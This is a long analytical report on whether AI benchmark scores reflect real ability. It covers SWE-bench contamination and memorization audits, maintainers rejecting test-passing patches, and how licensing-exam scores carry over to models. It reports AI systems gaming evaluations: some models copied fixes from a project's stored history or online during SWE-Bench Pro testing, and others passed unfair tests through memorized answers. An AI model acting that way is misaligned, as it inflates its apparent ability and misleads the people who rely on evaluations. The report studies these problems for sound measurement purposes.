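*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the tasks models had probably seen lowered the best models' scores less than those of weaker models. This is evidence against exposure as the main cause of rising scores, because the best models should then lose the most. The method counts a task as contaminated if the model can complete distinctive snippets from the project, a sign that it trained on that project, and the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended.

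The filter left 174 of Verified's 500 tasks for Claude 4 models. The highest-scoring agent, which ran on a different model, scored 78.8% on the full benchmark and 74.7% on the tasks left for its model. For the best submission from each model, the relative drop in pass rate shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Drops were larger on harder tasks. On tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, all of the top ten agents lost more than 20% of their original pass rate, but Verified has only 42 such tasks, and no more than 25 remained after filtering.

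This method can miss exposure because a task counts as clean if later developers removed or rewrote the fix. A model could still have read the fix in an older copy of the code, the original pull request or the benchmark's own files. The results also stop in October 2025.

Anthropic published a check for memorized solutions in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorized the reference. Anthropic instructed it to ignore similarities that any competent solution would share. At its main cutoff, Anthropic removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench versions as suspicious. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

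Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement, but acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks. It describes one patch that reproduced the reference solution's exact helper functions. The auditor looks for copied code and comments, so it could easily miss a case like `edit_only`, in which a model recalls a name and writes the rest itself. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other benchmarks, and suggests memorization as a possible reason for the difference. Even if that is the reason, most of the improvement also appears on other benchmarks.

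Newer models do not necessarily memorize less, though. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole programs from a specification, then counts how many 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the public original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks on which more than half of the sequences matched. Eight other models had none. These tasks differ from Verified's, so the overlap can't be subtracted from Opus 5's 97.0%, but it is a good reason not to assume that the decline Wu and colleagues found has continued.

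Models can also find the answer during the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that some setups let models find the fix in the project's stored history or online. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. With a replacement test, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

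### The 83.6% ceiling

OpenAI's audit of Verified gives another way to look for passes that models shouldn't have been able to get. If the tests for the 82 faulty tasks rejected all correct work, a model could legitimately pass at most 418 tasks, or 83.6%.

Claude Opus 5 passed 485 tasks and failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks.

The 83.6% ceiling is only an estimate. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might pass some of them fairly, by guessing a function's name from the project's conventions or by noticing a related bug and fixing that too. The reviewers may also have wrongly judged some tasks faulty. Either would make the true ceiling higher. Any impossible tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit would make it lower.

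GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, one of the first signs of contamination the company noticed. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, that leaves 51 that GPT-5.2 had not solved, and the ceiling rises to 89.8%. The `edit_only` case shows how a model can pass an unfair test through recall, but it is the only one OpenAI explains in detail, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the other 30 through lucky or well-informed guesses.

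Later scores were higher still. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forecaster wrote that they hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible. A score that high means that many supposedly unfair tests were passable, that models had information from outside the prompt, or both. To find out which, someone would have to examine the passing patches one by one.

### What maintainers would accept

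A patch that a model did not memorize can pass the tests and still be useless to the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the benchmark's test results with the judgement of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of Verified's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

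The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. For its main analysis, METR used patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed that maintainers would have rejected the rest.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

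After this adjustment, the test scores were still 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores on average (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and about 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, so they understate how much the adjusted gap could vary. The gap would still be about 16 points with a 55% baseline, and it would be about 30 points with an 81% baseline.

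The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. The share of accepted patches barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. That share doesn't reflect the progress made, because many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

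A maintainer who dislikes a patch normally asks for changes, and the contributor sends a new version. The agents in the study had no chance to revise, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better instructions might have fixed many style problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they usually rely on, and may have recognized some of the human patches. In the models' favour, METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The study covers only one benchmark and one agent setup.

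When a test score rises, it matters more whether the maintainers' acceptance rate rises with it than how large the gap between them is. If models were only getting better at fitting the tests, their scores would climb while the acceptance rate stayed flat. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. This is weak evidence that test-fitting contributed to the rise.

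*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a LessWrong post, draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's data, that models' programming abilities had not improved for over a year. It fits several curves to the data and finds that a flat line predicts the merge rates better than a rising one. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, which also treats a patch that fails outright and a working patch with poor style as equally bad.

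Merging isn't a perfect standard either. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents made on GitHub. That is higher than METR's figure, but people chose the tasks in the GitHub sample, and many of the agents could revise their work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review, and another that only 35.7% of the rejected ones were clear failures by the agent. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 of 30 merged patches meant to speed up software either didn't significantly speed it up or made it slower.

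### Why METR found so few unfair tests

METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every failing patch seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task, or 3.7%, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's audit. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, did a smaller check in 2025.

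| Source | Which tasks | What reviewers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 27 tasks with failed patches, from a pilot and a later check | A failed patch that a maintainer would accept | 1 of 27 (3.7%) |
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | Faults in the tests or the task description | 82 of 138 (59.4%) |
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents solved | Unclear issues or overly strict tests | 14 of 40 (35%) |

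OpenAI, like Brand and Denain, examined tasks that strong models kept failing, which were the most likely to be faulty. Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks in the whole benchmark were faulty. METR's failed patches included some from weaker models, which fail many sound tasks because their code is wrong.

METR also asked a different question from OpenAI. When an unfair test fails a bad patch, METR records a correct rejection, while OpenAI records a faulty task. METR's maintainers were also strict, rejecting about a third of the human-written patches. They might have rejected a working patch for its style after a test had wrongly failed it for its function names, and METR would not have counted that as a test error.

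Finally, METR's sample of 27 tasks is very small. One case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19% even if METR had drawn the tasks at random, which it did not. The result reasonably supports METR's assumption about the models it studied, but it can't show that Verified's tests are fair to today's best models, whose few remaining failures are much more likely to involve faulty tasks.

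### How much of the rise is ability?

On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 tasks to 587. The higher of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks is 249. Even if the later model passed all of those and the earlier one passed none, removing them would leave 338 passes, about twice as many as before. Broken tasks alone therefore can't explain the rise. This calculation doesn't rule out exposure or weak tests among the tasks that OpenAI didn't flag.

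Results on new tasks are better evidence that high scores don't just reflect exposure to the answers. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports results from February 2026 on 57 fresh pull requests. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 65.3%, and the next five models scored between 60.9% and 64.4%. With so few tasks, chance could move each score up or down by about 12 points, so the ranking of the six means very little. But the models could hardly have memorized these fixes, and they still did about twice as well as GPT-4o did on Verified, where it may have seen some of the answers.

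Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on Verified, 15 points more than on the fresh tasks. Exposure may account for part of that difference, and the fresh tasks may also be harder. Scores also depend on the agent and settings. GPT-5.4-mini scored 73.0% on Verified in Vals AI's test and 46.8% in Chen and colleagues' test, though both used the same agent software.

Large differences between models seem more reliable than the scores themselves. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed about 30 points ahead of the two GPT models, while GPT-5.4-mini lost its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5.1. Wu and colleagues found that models with higher reported scores dropped less without the contaminated tasks, and concluded that the benchmark still reflects real progress. Verified can therefore distinguish a model at 45% from one at 75%, but it can't reliably rank the top three on Vals AI's list,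 which scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, because only four tasks separate first from third.

Verified tests a fairly narrow ability. According to Brand and Denain, about 90% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. They wrote in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. Given METR's results, that claim depends on whether "fix" means passing the tests or writing a change the project would accept.

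No one has repeated METR's study with the models that now score above 90%. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores 70.0% on Vals AI's list. The closest thing to an update is FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says they test whether a patch is good enough to merge. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria, which cover style and project conventions as well as behaviour. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggle with the benchmark. Cognition, which created it, sells a coding agent and chose difficult tasks on purpose, so low scores there don't show how often maintainers would reject a newer model's patches for the easier bugs in Verified.

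## What does a professional exam certify, and what does a model's score leave out?

Doctors in the United States must pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to get a licence, and in most states new lawyers must pass a bar exam. CLEAR's *Licensure Examinations*, guidance for licensing boards, states that the sole purpose of such an exam is to identify people with the minimum knowledge and experience to do the job safely. It rules out using the exam to pick the top candidates.

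AI developers use the same questions to measure a model's medical or legal ability, and they report the share it gets right or its rank among human candidates. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams.

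### From a survey of practice to a pass mark

Examiners start by finding out what new practitioners do at work. In 2019, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the bar exam that most states use, surveyed lawyers about the work of colleagues in their first three years. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* reports 14,846 usable responses. Between them, the lawyers rated 179 tasks by how often new lawyers do them and how much they matter, along with 77 areas of knowledge and 36 skills and personal qualities. Among the tasks, spotting the issues in a client's case and researching case law came near the top, while drafting constitutional amendments came near the bottom.

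A panel of lawyers then turns the ratings into a content plan, which lists the exam's subjects and gives each one a weight. Tasks count for more if they are common and critical. A rule of thumb is to consider a task only if at least half of new practitioners do it. This makes sense for a general licence but leaves out most specialist work.

Some of what the lawyers rated highly is hard to measure with an exam. Integrity was among the five most critical qualities, but NCBE concedes that it is difficult to teach and even harder to test reliably. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, who want states to offer other routes into the profession, add in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam can't test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate.

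Another panel sets the pass mark. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes the most common procedure, the modified Angoff method. Each panellist imagines a group of candidates who are only just good enough to practise, and estimates what proportion of them would answer each question correctly. If a panellist expects 70 out of 100 to get a question right, that question adds 0.7 to the panellist's total for the exam. The pass mark is the average of the panellists' totals.

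The task is difficult because panellists who qualified long ago may expect too much of a beginner, and others may not realise how intensively candidates prepare. Exam bodies therefore use other evidence as well. According to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025), when the USMLE raised the pass mark of its Step 2 Clinical Knowledge exam from 214 to 218 in July 2025, its committee considered advice from outside panels of doctors and educators, surveys of medical schools and examinees, recent trends in scores, and the precision of the scores.

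Politics also affects what score counts as competent. Nevada Lawyer (2023) points out that states set different pass marks for the same multiple-choice part of the bar exam: 133 in New York, 138 in Nevada and 139 in California, which required 144 until 2020.

All this work supports one decision, pass or fail. ACS Ventures (2023), a testing consultancy, told a California licensing board that the passing standard is set at minimum competency and is "not about predicting success". The examiners have built a case for treating a score of 218 differently from 217, but not for treating a score far above the pass mark as a sign of an outstanding doctor, which is roughly how people read a model's score of 95%.

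### What the examiners can take for granted

Passing the exam isn't enough to get a licence. According to Margolis and colleagues, licensing bodies usually also require a course of education and a period of supervised work. Many check character as well. The Wisconsin Board of Bar Examiners investigates the character and fitness of every candidate, including those whose law degree lets them join the profession without sitting the exam.

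With these other checks in place, examiners can leave a lot out of the exam. They can assume that a typical human candidate:

- has worked with real patients or clients while a supervisor watched, and would have heard about it if the work was dangerous;
- can do the ordinary things that the job requires, such as noticing that a patient is confused or asking a follow-up question;
- has not read the exam questions and their answers beforehand, because the exam body spends a great deal of effort on keeping them secret;
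- will still be the same person, with much the same knowledge and habits, when they start work;
- has a licence, an income and a reputation to lose if they do harm.

A model that passes a professional exam has not been supervised through a residency (a new doctor's years of hospital training), and its developer may replace it with a new version a month after the test. The score also depends on the prompt and settings used in the test, which a hospital or law firm may not use.

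The closed-book rule also means something different for a model. Margolis and colleagues remark that if a layperson could pass a licensing exam by looking up the answers with unlimited time, the result would be meaningless. A model takes the exam without notes, but it has absorbed a huge amount of reference material in training, which puts it somewhere between the layperson and an ordinary candidate. Remembering is easy for a model, but Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Matching is not Reasoning* that exams work for people because remembering enough medicine is the hard part, and people who remember it can generally be trusted to apply it.

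### Do scores predict how people practise?

The ideal study of a licensing exam would let everyone practise and then check whether those who passed did better than those who failed. Margolis and colleagues call this impossible, because people who fail never get a licence. Researchers mostly have to compare high scorers with low scorers among those who passed. Because this leaves out the weakest candidates, the link between scores and performance in practice tends to look weaker than it is.

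Doctors' licensing exam scores do seem to be linked to their patients' survival. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 patients whom 1,744 doctors treated in Pennsylvania hospitals for a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. After adjusting for factors including the patients' age and other illnesses, they found that patients of doctors who scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so this is roughly 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

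An earlier analysis by Norcini and colleagues found a 5.51% reduction in the odds, but it used the same Pennsylvania data, so the two results are not independent. Several researchers on the newer study work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that its exam matters. The medical blog behind The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) took nearly 45 minutes to list its criticisms of the earlier paper. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* objects that modern healthcare is a team effort, so crediting a patient's outcome to one doctor's exam score oversimplifies it. Abulela and colleagues' figures give this some support, since differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality and differences between hospitals for 12%.

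Other studies support the same conclusion, though. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) runs a voluntary specialist exam that doctors take after residency. Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths* reports on a study of 6,898 new hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays, in which a score in the top quarter was associated with an 8% reduction in deaths within seven days. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) emphasises that supervisors' ratings from residency showed no such link, which suggests that watching a person work is not always more informative than a multiple-choice test. A study cited by Margolis and colleagues found that licensing and certification scores in Quebec predicted the quality of preventive care and of treatment for chronic illness four to seven years later.

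The evidence for lawyers is weaker. Researchers in Nevada compared the bar exam scores of 524 recently licensed lawyers with ratings from supervisors, colleagues, judges and the lawyers themselves. Neither the multiple-choice scores nor the essay scores were closely related to the ratings. The researchers concluded that the exam is not "a robust indicator of what it takes to be a 'good' lawyer", as UC Law SF (2025) quotes them. Only 37% of the eligible lawyers took part, and all of them had passed the exam, so the study could have missed a real link.

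Two other studies get around the missing failures by looking at lawyers who never had to take the exam. In the 1980s, four states stopped letting some law graduates practise without it. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, finds that lawyers licensed before and after this change received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences then appeared and grew, but they were still modest after twenty years. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* finds no difference in public discipline between Wisconsin lawyers who took the exam and those who didn't, although it cites a few earlier studies in which people who struggled on the bar exam were more likely to commit misconduct. Sanctions are a crude measure, since a lawyer can be mediocre for decades without being disciplined.

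Even the better medical evidence doesn't apply to models. It comes from people who had all been through medical school and residency. Among them, a high score may partly reflect diligence or good teaching, which would help their patients anyway. A model can get the same score without having whatever helped the patients.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines 200 multiple-choice questions with written tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 points, and most states that use the exam require 270.

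The bar examiners don't publish percentiles for this exam, and OpenAI's technical report doesn't give a source for its figure. The likely source is a chart from Illinois, which used to publish percentiles for its own, very similar exam. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

Most people sit the bar exam in July, soon after law school. The majority of February candidates have already failed in July, and repeat candidates score much lower on average, so the 90th percentile is much easier to reach in February. On an Illinois chart for July, the same GPT-4 score is at about the 68th percentile. Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are retaking the exam, and they score about 16 points lower than first-time takers on the multiple-choice part.

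The choice of norm group makes a huge difference to GPT-4's rank:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. On that curve, about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270 and fail, and GPT-4 scores higher than all of them. It also scores higher than about 32 of the 70 who pass, which puts it at roughly the 45th percentile of that group, though people usually quote the 48th.

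The right row depends on the claim. First-time candidates are the natural group for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates. Those who passed are a better group for comparing it with lawyers, but they are new lawyers who have often just spent eight to ten weeks studying full time for this exam. An experienced lawyer who took it without that preparation might well do worse. Candidates also gain almost nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so their scores may not show the best they could do.

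The score depends on how the model is prompted. An attempt to repeat the multiple-choice result nearly matched the original, with 75.6% of answers correct against 75.7%. But GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and detailed instructions. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates on this part of the exam.

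The score on the written part is more doubtful. Official graders use a detailed marking guide, and they all mark the same 30 practice essays first to make sure they agree. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had legal training but reported neither a marking guide nor any training as bar graders. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland. Nobody knows what scores those answers received, and Maryland's examiners describe the answers as neither average passes nor necessarily perfect. The first round of grading wasn't blind, but independent lawyers later marked samples without knowing who had written them and gave equal or higher scores.

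The researchers replied that their grading was unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. This is fair, because GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. Grading errors affect its rank much more. If its true score on the written part were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates on that part to about the 24th.

Even so, GPT-4 was a startling improvement on its predecessor. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, and GPT-4, one generation later, scored at the 62nd.

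### From exam questions to hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested whether MedQA scores carry over to real patients. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for notes in which a doctor had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They matched each question to ten patients. The models then had to reach the doctor's decision from the patient's notes, without a list of options.

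The researchers summarised the link with a measure they call α:

α = P(correct on the real case, given a correct answer to the exam question)

α would be 1 if MedQA predicted practice perfectly, and would equal the model's overall accuracy on real cases if MedQA predicted nothing. The table shows three of the seven models. Its last column is calculated from the other three columns, assuming they all cover the same questions.

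| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases after a right exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | about 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | about 0.26 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | about 0.09 |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that α is hardly higher than overall accuracy, so a right answer on the exam does not strongly predict success with similar patients. This is clearly true of GPT-4. For the other two models, comparing α with overall accuracy understates the link, because the overall figure includes the cases used to calculate α. Llama 3 was right about 56% of the time when it had answered the matching exam question correctly and about 39% of the time when it hadn't, so its exam answers do help predict how it handles related patients. But even after a right answer on the exam, no model in the study got more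 than 56% of the real cases right.

The correlation between the seven models' rankings on MedQA and on real cases was about zero, so MedQA did not help in choosing between them. Llama 3 ranked first on the real cases but second to last on MedQA. The paper's text lists GPT-4 as first on MedQA, but its table lists PMY MedLlama, a version of Llama adapted for medicine.

GPT-4's result is particularly hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer when shown the hospital notes. If the researchers counted those cases as errors, the 28% figure could reflect caution or a formatting problem as much as a lack of medical knowledge. Giving no answer may be bad for a doctor who needs one, but it is a different fault from a wrong diagnosis.

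The researchers acknowledge that the matching has weaknesses too. Two patients can take the same drug for different reasons, so a case that shares only its answer with an exam question may not need the same knowledge. The doctor may also have had other sensible options. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from the matching and the loss of the answer options, rather than from a failure to apply medical knowledge to patients.

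MedQA's content also differs from the hospital's records, with proportionally more about diagnosis and less about treatment. The hospital notes mention many more medical concepts than the exam questions do, so a model has to sort out which ones matter.

All seven models are now old. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 96% on MedQA, compared with 71% for GPT-4 in this study. The results can't tell us how well today's models handle hospital records, but the same method could be used to test them.

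### Newer tests of medical practice

In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge (mostly from exams), 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on USMLE-style exams but 45% to 69% on the practice benchmarks. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

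The two ranges come from different models, tasks and scoring methods, so the reviewers did not pool them. Among the practice benchmarks, MedAgentBench counts how many of 300 tasks a model completes in a simulated hospital record system, while HealthBench scores conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. A 60% on one has no obvious relation to a 60% on the other, or to 90% on an exam. The classification is also debatable, since the practice group includes a benchmark made from the Swedish licensing exam. Some gap is likely, but its size depends heavily on how difficult the makers chose to make each practice benchmark.

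A comparison is more informative when only the format changes. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which models diagnosed 82% of cases correctly from a traditional written summary but 62.7% when the information came out over several turns of conversation with a patient.

Real work also usually involves several decisions in a row. In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) took 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four questions about the same patient, and counted a case as solved only if the model answered every question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.9% of the questions correctly but solved only 79.9% of the cases. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83.5% and 65.6%.

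These drops are almost entirely arithmetic, for the same reason that an agent is less likely to succeed three times in a row than once. Cha and colleagues calculated how many cases each model would solve if its errors were independent, and the results, 76.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 64.4% for GPT-4o, were close to the real ones. The same arithmetic applies to human candidates. Because each question was put to the model in a separate conversation, the study can't show whether a model sticks to a sensible plan for a patient. It is still a reminder that a pass mark of 60% allows many mistakes, and that the right diagnosis doesn't make up for the wrong drug.

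A model's exam score also leaves out the person using the model. Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public used medical scenarios to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Participants using a model had to decide what to tell it and which of its suggestions to believe.

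Doctors do not always benefit either. Gong and colleagues mention randomised trials in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' clinical reasoning, even though GPT-4 diagnosed better by itself. These results weaken the claim that a high exam score means better care, but they don't show that the model lacks medical ability. The models tested are also now at least two years old, and people may have become better at using models since.

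### When the right answer is missing

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, but a doctor seeing a patient has to notice when none of the likely explanations fits.

Wen and colleagues tested how much models rely on this guarantee. They gave eight models questions from four medical benchmarks, then took samples of 100 questions that the models had answered correctly and changed them in three ways. They shuffled the options, reworded the question without changing its medical content, or removed the right answer so that "none of the above" was correct.

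Shuffling the options had little effect on most of the larger models but often hurt the small ones, which suggests that the small models had memorized some of the answers. Rewording had mixed effects. Every model, including OpenAI's o1, did worse when the right answer was removed. When "none of the above" appeared as an option, the models still often picked one of the wrong answers. When it appeared only in the instructions, most models responded correctly less than 40% of the time, on questions they had previously got right.

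This matters for any product that offers a model a fixed list of diagnoses or treatments, because the list will sometimes be incomplete. Ordinary exam scores barely measure how a model handles an incomplete list. Gong and colleagues found only three knowledge benchmarks with any questions for which "insufficient information" was a valid answer.

Wen and colleagues did not test doctors on the altered questions. They expect people would do well on them, but they also point out that people learn exam tactics, and a candidate who has spent years picking the best of four options might do the same here.

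## Do human tests measure the same thing in models as in people?

Suppose a person and a language model both score 90% on a medical exam. Treating the two scores as equivalent assumes measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of giving each answer, regardless of group. In symbols, F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ), where F is the probability distribution of the answers X, θ is ability and g is the group (here, people or models).

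Examiners normally check whether a test measures the same thing in different groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers. If a question is harder for one group than for equally able members of another, either the question tests something besides the intended ability, or the ability works differently in the two groups.

### Better overall, or good at different questions?

The simplest statistical model of a test, the one-parameter or Rasch model, puts each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale:

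P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a candidate's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for people, and an average candidate has an ability of 0. For a language model with an ability of 2, the order of difficulty might be the same as for people, or the reverse.

| Test-taker | Question A | Question B | Question C | Average |
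|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 73% | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Model, same difficulties as people | 95% | 88% | 73% | 85% |
| Model, difficulties reversed | 73% | 88% | 95% | 85% |

If the question difficulties are the same for the model as for people, the model has a uniform advantage and invariance holds. If they are reversed, invariance fails, because a person with an ability of 2 would have a 95% chance of answering question A correctly, while the model has only a 73% chance. The model's total score is the same in both cases, so researchers can't use it to distinguish them. They have to compare item facility, the share of test-takers who answer each question correctly, between people and models.

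### Four Spanish health exams

Spain uses multiple-choice exams to allocate specialist training places in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on the 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams. The configurations were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, got 94.8% right.

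The researchers had complete data from candidates and models for 828 questions. On average, 62.5% of the candidates who answered a question got it right, compared with 93.2% of the model configurations. The rank correlation between the share of candidates and the share of configurations that got each question right was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 would mean no relation.

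A ceiling effect partly explains this low figure. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so those questions can't be ranked by how difficult the models found them. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models that found the questions difficult in the same order as people but had the same advantage over people on every question. They set the advantage to match the models' real average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no run produced one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted that most candidates would miss, and every configuration would get right, about 51 questions, but the actual number was 147.

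This is evidence against a uniform advantage, but the simulation may exaggerate the gap. The 12 configurations are only four models with different settings, so they probably share many mistakes. If each has a 93% chance of answering a question correctly, 12 independent configurations would all get it right 42% of the time, while 12 that always gave the same answer would do so 93% of the time. A simulation that treats the configurations as independent, as the Rasch model normally does, would therefore predict too few questions that all of them get right, and too high a correlation. The researchers conclude only that the results don't fit the model they simulated, and don't claim to have found two separate abilities.

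For each question that at least 80% of candidates got right, at least half of the configurations were also right. The simulation produced the same pattern, so this result doesn't help decide whether the order of difficulty differs between models and people. But it mildly eases the worry that a high-scoring model might lack the basics, at least those the exam covers.

When the models were wrong, they picked the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Spreading errors in the same proportions as candidates would give 64.9%, which is close enough to the models' rate that the difference could be chance. Models and people may share misconceptions, or some wrong options may just be more plausible to any test-taker.

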